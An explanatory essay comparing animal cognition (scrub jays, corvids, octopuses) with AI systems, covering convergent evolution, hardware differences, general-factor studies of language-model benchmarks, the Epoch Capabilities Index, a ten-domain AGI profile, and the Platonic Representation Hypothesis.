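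Scrub jays also seem to guard against theft. In one experiment, hand-raised jays hid food either alone or while another jay watched, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had stolen food before moved theirs to new places if another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton suggest that the former thieves were using their own past to anticipate what another bird might do. In 2012, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, showing that a simulated bird could produce much of this behaviour if stress merely made it hide more food. James Thom and Clayton then tested the stress account on real jays and rejected it. Researchers have documented the behaviour well but still dispute what the birds understand about other minds.

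Güntürkün and Bugnyar collected results from many such tests. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Corvids and parrots | Apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Track an object that someone moves while it is hidden | Most tested species succeed | Apes succeed |
| Wait to exchange food for better food | Crows and ravens up to 3–6 minutes; Goffin cockatoos up to 1.5 minutes | Capuchin monkeys up to 40 seconds |
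| Wait to exchange food for more food | Crows, ravens and Goffin cockatoos at most about 20 seconds | Capuchins usually up to 20 seconds; macaques and chimpanzees up to 3–4 minutes |
| Find food by ruling out the other places | Most corvids succeed from visual clues but not from sounds; African grey parrots use both | Apes and most monkeys succeed, more readily from visual clues |
| Judge one's own memory | Large-billed crows can judge how they did on a test, but not how they will do | Rhesus monkeys can do both |

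Sceptics objected that researchers had tested birds in the few areas where they excel, above all hiding food. Some also suspected that trainers had unintentionally cued Alex, a grey parrot who used English words to say whether objects were the same or different. Güntürkün and Bugnyar reply that later studies used larger samples and touchscreens, which rule out cues from the experimenter. They conclude that bird cognition is broad, since corvids also form alliances, make up after fights and console each other.

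The profiles are similar but not identical, and they also differ within the crow family. A Clark's nutcracker can hide up to 30,000 pine seeds and find them up to six months later. But nutcrackers did no better than chance at finding food they had watched another bird hide a day earlier. Pinyon jays, which live in large groups, could still do this after two days. One explanation is that each species remembers what its way of life requires. Scrub jays are an exception, because they are less social but also remember other birds' hiding places very well.

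Inside the skull the picture is mixed. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023), in *Why birds are smart*, note that corvids and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, while chimpanzees, whose abilities are comparable, have brains of about 400 grams. But they also list four features that birds and mammals evolved independently and that complex cognition may require:

- many neurons in the areas that combine information
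- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control
- a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to the combining areas
- patterns of neural activity that can sustain working memory

Birds are evidence that intelligence does not need a cortex, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Cognition without cortex* (2016) raises the possibility that it does need the circuits that birds and mammals share. Two lineages are a small sample for such a claim, and they are not fully independent, because their forebrains developed from the same ancestral structure. Some circuits beneath the cortex probably go back about 535 million years, to an ancestor that we also share with lampreys.

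### Octopuses

The octopus is a more independent case. Its lineage split from ours well over 500 million years ago, and our last common ancestor was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, and more of them are in its eight arms than in its brain.

An octopus's arms can do a good deal without its brain. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended as it does in an intact animal, with a bend that travelled from base to tip. The brain can therefore leave much of the detail of a reach to the arm.

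An octopus's brain can still take control of an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze with room for only one arm and food in one of three compartments. The route took the arm out of the water, so it couldn't taste its way to the food, and the octopus had to find the right compartment by sight. Most learned to steer the arm there. The result counts against the popular idea that an octopus is nine separate minds.

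Other findings are less secure. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses that watched a trained octopus attack a red or a white ball usually attacked the same colour. Critics questioned the method, and it was unclear why an animal that lives alone and never meets its parents would learn by watching others. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carry halves of coconut shells and later assemble them into a shelter. Whether this is tool use depends on the definition, since a hermit crab also carries its shelter.

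Emery and Clayton stress the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that complex cognition evolved to handle relationships in a group. Most octopuses are solitary and live only a year or two. If they are as flexible as they appear, a demanding social life is not the only route to intelligence. But octopuses have not succeeded on nearly as wide a range of tests as apes or corvids have. They therefore support the claim that a flexible nervous system can have a very different layout more strongly than the claim that every layout can support the same abilities.

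### Eyes and technology

Biologists disagree about how inevitable such similarities were. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that small accidents decide which lineages survive, so if the history of life were run again, it would end differently and almost certainly not produce humans. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from convergence. He argued that physics and ecology allow a limited number of good solutions, so evolution keeps finding them, and that something like human intelligence was very likely to appear.

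The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Gould was mainly concerned with particular species and lineages, and Conway Morris with general properties such as vision, warm blood and intelligence. A replay of evolution might produce intelligent animals but no primates.

Eyes are the standard example of convergence. In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved independently at least 40 times. Octopuses and vertebrates each evolved an eye with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their common ancestor had no such eye. Both lineages did inherit some of the same light-sensitive proteins and control genes from that ancestor. But the fact that eyes evolved so many times is still good evidence that they are a likely outcome when animals move about in the light.

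Technology of the human kind, with fire, writing and machines, has appeared in only one lineage. Neanderthals and earlier humans also made sophisticated tools, but they were too closely related to us to count as separate cases. We can infer little from this about how probable such intelligence is, because only a species that has it can ask the question. We would observe at least one case whether technology arises on nearly every planet with animals or on one in a billion. Timing does not help much either, because the first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from following. The absence of another such lineage in over 500 million years of animal life is some evidence against Conway Morris, but we cannot calculate a probability from it.

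Neither reading of evolution applies directly to AI. Evolution could reach human intelligence only through a long series of animals that each had to survive and reproduce. Developers can discard a design, combine two others or train a system on what humans have already written. Human intelligence could therefore be a very unlikely product of evolution and still be easy for engineers to reproduce, because they have examples to learn from.

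### What the hardware makes easy

Korteling and colleagues expect machines to have different strengths from humans because of physical differences in speed, copying, communication, scaling and energy use. Some of their figures need qualification, but most of the differences are real.

Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, and at only about one metre per second in thin fibres. Korteling and colleagues say that signals in AI systems move at almost the speed of light. In optical fibre they reach about two-thirds of it, or 200 million metres per second, which is well over a million times faster than the fastest nerve signals. A nerve signal at top speed takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time a signal in optical fibre covers 250 kilometres, so a machine spread over a region could be as closely coordinated as a single brain. This doesn't make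 AI think a million times faster, because computers also spend time on arithmetic and on moving data in and out of memory. But it does help them run long chains of simple steps quickly, as in Deep Blue's search, whereas a person has to rely on recognising a few promising moves.

**Copying.** A skill that one person learns stays in that person's brain, and others must learn it for themselves. Developers can copy a trained network exactly to any machine that can run it. They can also run many copies at once and pool what the copies learn, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 program. Long learning times are therefore much less of a barrier for machines than for people. However, the copies have the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one will usually defeat them all. Copying a single skill into a differently built network is also much harder than copying the whole network, because the skill is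 spread over many connections.

**Communication.** Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. A fast link in a data centre carries 400 billion, about ten billion times as much. A group of machines could therefore combine observations in much more detail than a group of people could. Korteling and colleagues even expect that connected systems, such as self-driving cars at a crossroads, will hardly ever misunderstand each other. That holds only if the systems encode information in the same way. Separately trained networks cannot directly read each other's internal activity, and many AI agents now communicate in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous.

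**Scaling.** Engineers can add processors and storage to a computer without having to fit them inside a skull. A machine can keep a million records exactly, while a person has to summarise and forget. But chips and electricity are expensive, and a network that learns something new can lose older skills, so Korteling and colleagues go too far when they write that AI systems face almost no constraints on expansion or updating.

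A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Korteling and colleagues say that brains are "millions of times more efficient" than computers, but that depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a brain, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second on 700 watts. The brain is therefore about 35 times as efficient as the chip by Carlsmith's middle figure, and about 3,500 times by his highest. The gap would probably reach the millions only if matching the brain required simulating every neuron in detail.

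Learning also takes energy. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. An animal that has to find its own food can't get that much energy, so it must learn from few examples. A company can buy it, especially since it pays for training once and then uses the result in every copy.

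These differences make a machine's profile of abilities less like ours, but they are weaker evidence that its mechanism differs, because a computer can run the same method as a person at a higher speed.

### From possible designs to actual ones

The space of possible minds is large, but developers do not pick designs from it at random. Inferring that AI will be alien because most possible minds are alien gives every design the same weight, the mistake that weakened the no-free-lunch argument against general intelligence. Bridges resemble one another even though most possible arrangements of steel would not carry traffic. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* reopened Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, a reader asked the more useful question of which AIs a civilisation like ours could invent in the near future.

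Sloman's later work fills a gap in the argument by adding to the space of designs a "niche space" of possible sets of requirements. He judges a design by how well it meets the requirements of its niche. He expects no single right architecture, since biological diversity shows that many can succeed, each with its own trade-offs. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he makes the study of niches part of the study of minds. To predict what AI will be like, then, one needs to know its niche as well as the range of designs.

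The niche today's AI occupies is partly human, since large language models learn from human writing and do human work. Because most leading models also use the same kind of network and overlapping data, resemblances among them are weak evidence that all intelligence must take the same form. Other parts of the niche are not human. A model has no childhood, does not need to find food and can practise a task millions of times. If developers relied less on human text and more on automatic rewards or simulated worlds, they would be searching a different part of the space of possible intelligences.

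A shared task fixes the result but leaves the method open. Conway Morris's supporters could argue that tasks will still force AI towards our solutions, since buildings have to stand up and proofs have to be valid, whoever produces them. But human and octopus eyes must both form a sharp image under the same laws of optics, and they do it differently. Humans focus by changing the shape of the lens, while octopuses move it back and forth. Our nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while an octopus's run behind the cells and leave none. Güntürkün and Bugnyar similarly warn that two species that both cooperate or use tools may rely on different mental building blocks.

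How differently from us an intelligence could work depends on its task. A system that faces only a thousand possible questions could store the answers, but one that faces endless new questions must find patterns that hold in cases it has never seen, and there may be few good ways to do that. Machines that handle a broad range of questions could therefore converge somewhat on mechanisms like ours, though they would not need to share our slowness, forgetting or blind spots.

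## Do AI abilities rise together, and will there be a stage of human parity?

People often picture AI progress as a climb up a single ladder of intelligence, with narrow AI (specialist systems) near the bottom, humans somewhere in the middle, and superintelligence at the top. If this picture is accurate, a machine on its way up must pass through a stage of human parity, however brief, when it is about as intelligent as a person.

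### The ladder and its critics

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find this picture in two influential books. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers combined more methods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches rough parity with it, later equals all of humanity combined and then goes far beyond. The ladder describes the order in which AI reaches these levels, not how fast it does so. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" still rely on it, because intelligence has to be a single quantity to be plotted as one rising curve.

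That quantity has to combine how well a system does things with how many things it does. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive, and it ranks far below us only because it can do so little else. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can combine the two without making arbitrary choices. One would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure a system on all of them and merge the results. If one reasonable method gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, another about as reasonable will give it a very different figure.

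Suppose, for example, that a machine has five skills, at 8, 2, 1, 1/4 and 1/16 times the level of an ordinary adult. Their average is about 2.3, so the machine seems more than twice as intelligent as a person. The middle value is 1, or parity. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 0.76, which is below parity. Someone who thinks a mind is only as good as its weakest skill would say 1/16. The machine's skills don't determine which of these methods is right.

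Some weightings are justified for a particular purpose. An employer could weight tasks by their cost in wages, much as OpenAI's definition of AGI does, to learn which work a machine can take over. But the weights would change whenever wages did, and nobody would say that this made the machine more or less intelligent. The argument therefore counts only against a single ranking of minds meant to serve every purpose.

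The human level is also a moving standard. John McCarthy reputedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Korteling and colleagues quote a definition of AI as the study of making computers do things that people currently do better. By that definition, AI could never reach parity, because a task would stop counting as AI once computers did it as well as people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls AIs with a jagged profile, including today's chatbots, "savant systems". Chatbots are too versatile to count as narrow AI, but they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider uses the term "strict AGI" for a machine that nobody could distinguish from a normal human by its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks. Even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, they would still have to limit its strengths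 to make it strict AGI. She warns that anyone who expects strict AGI to arrive before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it is like ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if its behaviour comes from the same processes as ours. These two kinds of familiarity correspond closely to convergence in profile and convergence in mechanism. They expect AI to stay strange, and to become broadly capable without first going through a stage of having a human-like range of abilities overall.

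They also concede that how much a single scale leaves out depends on how closely abilities are related, which researchers can measure. One number discards little information about a system if abilities rise and fall together, but most of it if they are only weakly related.

### How researchers find a general factor

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The standard measure of this link is correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Vocabulary, memory, speed and spatial skill all correlate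 to some extent. Researchers have found similar patterns in orangutans, dogs and deer.

To summarise such a pattern, a researcher can look for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. This is the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the component accounts for the following share of the total variance (a measure of how widely scores spread):

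$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If ten tests are unrelated, the first component accounts for 10% of the variance, because it can capture no more than a single test contributes. If the tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, its share is about 50%, and at 0.73 it is about 76%. Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test, including luck and marking errors. When one dimension dominates the result, psychologists call it a general factor. In people, it usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

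A general factor need not reflect a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise just because tests overlap in the skills they use. If a mind had no general ability, only 100 unrelated small skills, and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 25 of their 50 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the human figure.

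A general factor also describes differences between test-takers, not how good any of them are. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a maths test and 10, 15 and 20 on a spatial test, where an ordinary adult would score 50 and 90. The models' two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one dimension explains every difference between the models. Yet all three are better than the adult at maths and far worse at spatial reasoning. A strong general factor among AI systems would justify ranking them against each other on a single scale, but it would not show that people belong on that scale or that the systems' abilities are any less jagged.

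### What the studies of language models found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made the first such study of language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), plain next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%).

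The abilities did not always improve together. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at next-word prediction. However, 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor description fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They took thousands from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, well above the human figure. Based on the standard theory of human abilities, Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, but they found only one, which combined reading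 with knowledge.

The comparison with people exaggerates the difference. Tests of AI models often have hundreds of questions, which makes them very reliable, while tests for people have to be shorter because people tire. Less reliable tests correlate less, and when Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest AI tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The AI tests were also more alike because none was spatial, and similar tests correlate more. The verbal parts of a leading human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, not far below 0.63.

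Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed more recent models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its large benchmark weights were positive. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on agentic coding.

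Many of the models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from models that had similar scores. This may make abilities look somewhat more closely related than they are.

Two studies from 2026 tried to find out what the general factor consists of. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examined 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of the study's main benchmarks.

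| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general factor with 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Not given | First component with about half |
| Kearns | Open models on a leaderboard | 19 | 0.64 | One factor with 72% of the variance that the tests share |
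| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | First component with 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's first component would have explained at least 20% of the variation even if his five benchmarks had been unrelated, whereas the minimum with 27 tests is below 4%. Kearns's 72% excludes the variation specific to each test.

The studies also differ in how many factors they found. *ADELE technical blog* attributes this mainly to changes in the models sampled and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few cognitive abilities. But every study in the table found that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others.

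### General ability, or shared size and training?

Abilities can correlate without depending on each other. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, foot size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Release date has a similar effect among AI models. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2020 at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models from both years. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures.

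Krakauer allowed for this by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the pattern. But models that were good for their time on one benchmark were usually good for their time on the others.

Size is another shared cause. Models with more parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network) usually score higher. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Kearns calculated the score expected from each model's size and compared only the differences from that score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

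Even the single dominant factor may partly reflect how benchmarks are scored. Percentages bunch together near 0 and 100, so Kearns also tried a transformation that stretches out both ends of the scale. The factor that had accounted for 72% of the shared variance then split into two of similar size, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%. The transformation seems to be the main cause of the split, although Kearns attributes much of it to including model size in the analysis. Without model size, the transformed scores still produced almost the same split.

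Much remains after these corrections, but it may not be general ability. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of equal size can be trained with very different amounts of text and computing power. A well-funded developer can also afford good data for every subject.

Krakauer makes the bolder claim that the general factor peaked and is now breaking up as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the following six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group contains only four models, and with so few, the first component would often explain more than half the variance even if the scores were random. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single sample, the component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout.

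He also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The general factor on his five benchmarks is close to a simple average, and subtracting the average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero. If those remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25.

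The pairs that stayed correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics was correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises. This might reflect a difference between hard reasoning and careful execution, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger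 but inconclusive evidence, because training on one kind of task may still help with others.

Correlations between finished models cannot settle this. Researchers could settle it by training a model on one subject and measuring how much it improves at subjects left out of the training. Epoch AI proposes an easier test, finding a benchmark unlike anything in a model's training and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

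The answer matters for convergence in breadth. In the deep world, general progress would tend to bring the human abilities that AI still lacks. In the contingent world, developers would have to work on each of them, and might not get to those with little commercial value for a long time. Neither world implies convergence in profile, since even a perfectly general ability could make a machine much better at mathematics than at housework.

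### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because scores agree so well, it is possible to compress them into one number. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which solves a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. But if model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, the test they share allows a comparison. The method extends this to hundreds of overlapping results with the formula

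$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the capability of model m, and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope, α, is large if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

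Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%. Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer starts with the same guess for every model and every benchmark, predicts all the scores, and adjusts its guesses until the predictions are as close as possible to the real results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

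The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the published index by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than one at 20. Only differences between scores can be compared, and even these depend on the shape of σ.

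Ho and colleagues say that no single number really captures a model's capabilities, but they chose one for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at repairing real software and worse on a test that uses images, and Google's Gemini models doing the reverse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for some fields. A model that scores 155 overall can do as well in mathematics as expected of a model that scores 160.

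The index is a good way to compare general-purpose models with each other, but a poor measure of how close they are to people. It gives each benchmark a single difficulty, estimated from the results of AI models. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people solved easily and models long found very hard, would need separate difficulties for people and models. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. A rising index shows that models are getting better at what benchmarks measure, but no score on it marks the human level.

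### A profile in ten domains

Comparing models with people requires measuring each ability separately against a human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in October 2025 for the ten domains in their definition of AGI. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by factor analysis. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the base. Each domain is worth ten points, so a machine that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100.

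| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gap was in storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero. A model could use the text it was given, but it kept nothing it had learned after a conversation ended unless extra software saved notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such notes, and very long inputs, as workarounds for the missing ability. Both models also lost points on retrieval because they too often stated falsehoods as if they remembered them. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so these scores don't measure the size of the gaps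 today.

Abilities rose only partly together between the two models. Seven of the ten domains improved in two and a half years, as the correlations between benchmarks would suggest. But reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, while speed and both parts of long-term memory did not change. The general factor could not have revealed this lack of progress, because an ability that every model lacks creates no differences between models.

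The total depends heavily on weighting the domains equally. GPT-5 would get 97% of the available points if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but 27% if only the three kinds of memory did. Equal weights are a natural choice if the aim is breadth, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that the number of domains is also a choice. GPT-5 would have scored higher if memory had been one domain instead of three.

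Human tests may also leave out abilities that matter. Psychologists designed them to measure differences between people, so they tend to omit abilities that every healthy adult has. None of the ten domains covers handling objects, for example. The profile also cannot show how far a model exceeds an educated adult, because each domain contributes at most ten points. GPT-5 would get the same ten points for mathematics whether it was slightly or far better than that adult.

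### The overshoot argument

That hidden excess is the reason to doubt that there will ever be a stage of human parity. The machine described earlier has five skills, at 8, 2, 1, 1/4 and 1/16 times the human level. If all of them double every year, the weakest will reach the human level in four years. By then the strongest will be at 128 times the human level, still 128 times the weakest, because equal growth doesn't change the ratio between them.

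Developers might concentrate on the weakest skill because it holds the whole system back. If that skill quadruples every year while the others double, it catches up in two years, by which time the strongest has risen from 8 to 32.

| Skill | Now | All double yearly: after four years | Weakest quadruples yearly: after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 128 | 32 |
| B | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 16 | 4 |
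| D | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |

Focusing on weaknesses makes the overshoot smaller and brings parity sooner, but it does not produce a human-like machine. Even if developers stopped improving the other skills once each reached the human level, skill A would still be at 8 when the last one caught up. For all five to be at 1 at the same time, A would have to get worse. Training can damage old skills, as it seems to have damaged next-word prediction in the models Burnell and colleagues studied, but developers have little reason to want this.

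The date of parity also depends on how we combine the skills into one score. By the simple average, the machine with five skills has already passed us. If every skill doubles yearly, it will pass us in about five months by the geometric mean and in four years by its weakest skill. Someone who expects a single moment of parity could reasonably place it anywhere in that range.

The example assumes that skills come in multiples of the human level, but for most skills "128 times the human level" has no clear meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six of ten maths questions right is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Ratings based on wins have equal steps, but they measure the chance of beating an opponent. If my chance of outscoring you rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, I have gained two equal steps on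 such a scale, but not two units of mathematical ability. A few quantities have real multiples, such as typing speed, cost and the number of digits one can remember.

A weaker form of the argument still holds, and it requires only a judgement of who is better at each task, not how many times better. As long as a machine keeps the leads it already has over people, it will still have them when it catches up on its last weakness. How far it will exceed people by then is unknown, and for some tasks the margin must be small. For example, a machine could read a bus timetable faster than a careful adult, but not much more accurately.

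The example also treats the skills as separate, but most jobs combine them. A programmer who writes brilliant code but forgets the project every night is not eight times as useful as an ordinary one. A machine's weakest necessary skill may keep it below human level at a job for years. Once that skill improves, the others are already strong, so the machine could quickly go from inadequate to far better than people. The period of parity would then be even shorter for jobs than for separate skills.

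A machine can stay within the human range at a single task for a long time, because people's abilities differ so much. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played tournament chess at the level of a modest amateur, and 30 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion. Throughout that time, some human players were about as good as the best program. But this parity was limited to chess, while computers were already far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at conversation.

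AI may also never catch up at some skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep an advantage somewhere as long as our architecture differs from AI's. But a different architecture doesn't guarantee this, because an AI could have a quite different profile of abilities from ours without being worse at anything. The last column of the table gives an example, a machine that is level with us at two skills and well ahead at three. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a human-like stage is therefore stronger than their case that AI will always lack something we have.

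## Do AI systems come to represent the world as brains do?

A machine whose strengths differ greatly from ours could still work partly as a brain does, so convergence in mechanism needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from comparing representations. When a neural network processes a photograph, each of its layers (successive stages of computation) produces a long list of numbers. Recording from the brain of a person or animal looking at the same photograph also gives a list, with one number for each neuron or small patch of tissue. Positions in the two lists don't correspond, so researchers compare the relations between items. For example, they check whether both systems represent a beagle as more like a wolf than like a bus.

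### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on photographs and networks trained on sentences are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. The paper compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall, because photographs and sentences are different projections of one world.

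Huh and colleagues propose three causes. The first is training on many tasks. A network that only has to separate cows from camels can rely on the background, since cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If it also has to judge distances, name breeds and describe what each animal is doing, the background is no longer enough, and fewer representations will work. The second is capacity. Two small networks may both be unable to express the best representation and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. The third is the bias toward simple solutions that Goldblum and colleagues found. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with network size, which would stop large networks from using their spare capacity to fit the same data in different, complicated ways.

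The argument about tasks does not apply to specialist systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a network that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane might share very little. The other two arguments assume that there is a single best representation, or a single simplest one, for networks to find.

Huh and colleagues can prove convergence for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, each with one picture and one phrase that no other event shares. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it does this perfectly, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

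$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a) and P(b) are how often each observation occurs, and P(a,b) is how often they occur together. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of all minutes. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01% of minutes. If they coincide in 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Because every event has its own picture and its own phrase, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for phrases. A vision network and a language network therefore end up with the same similarities.

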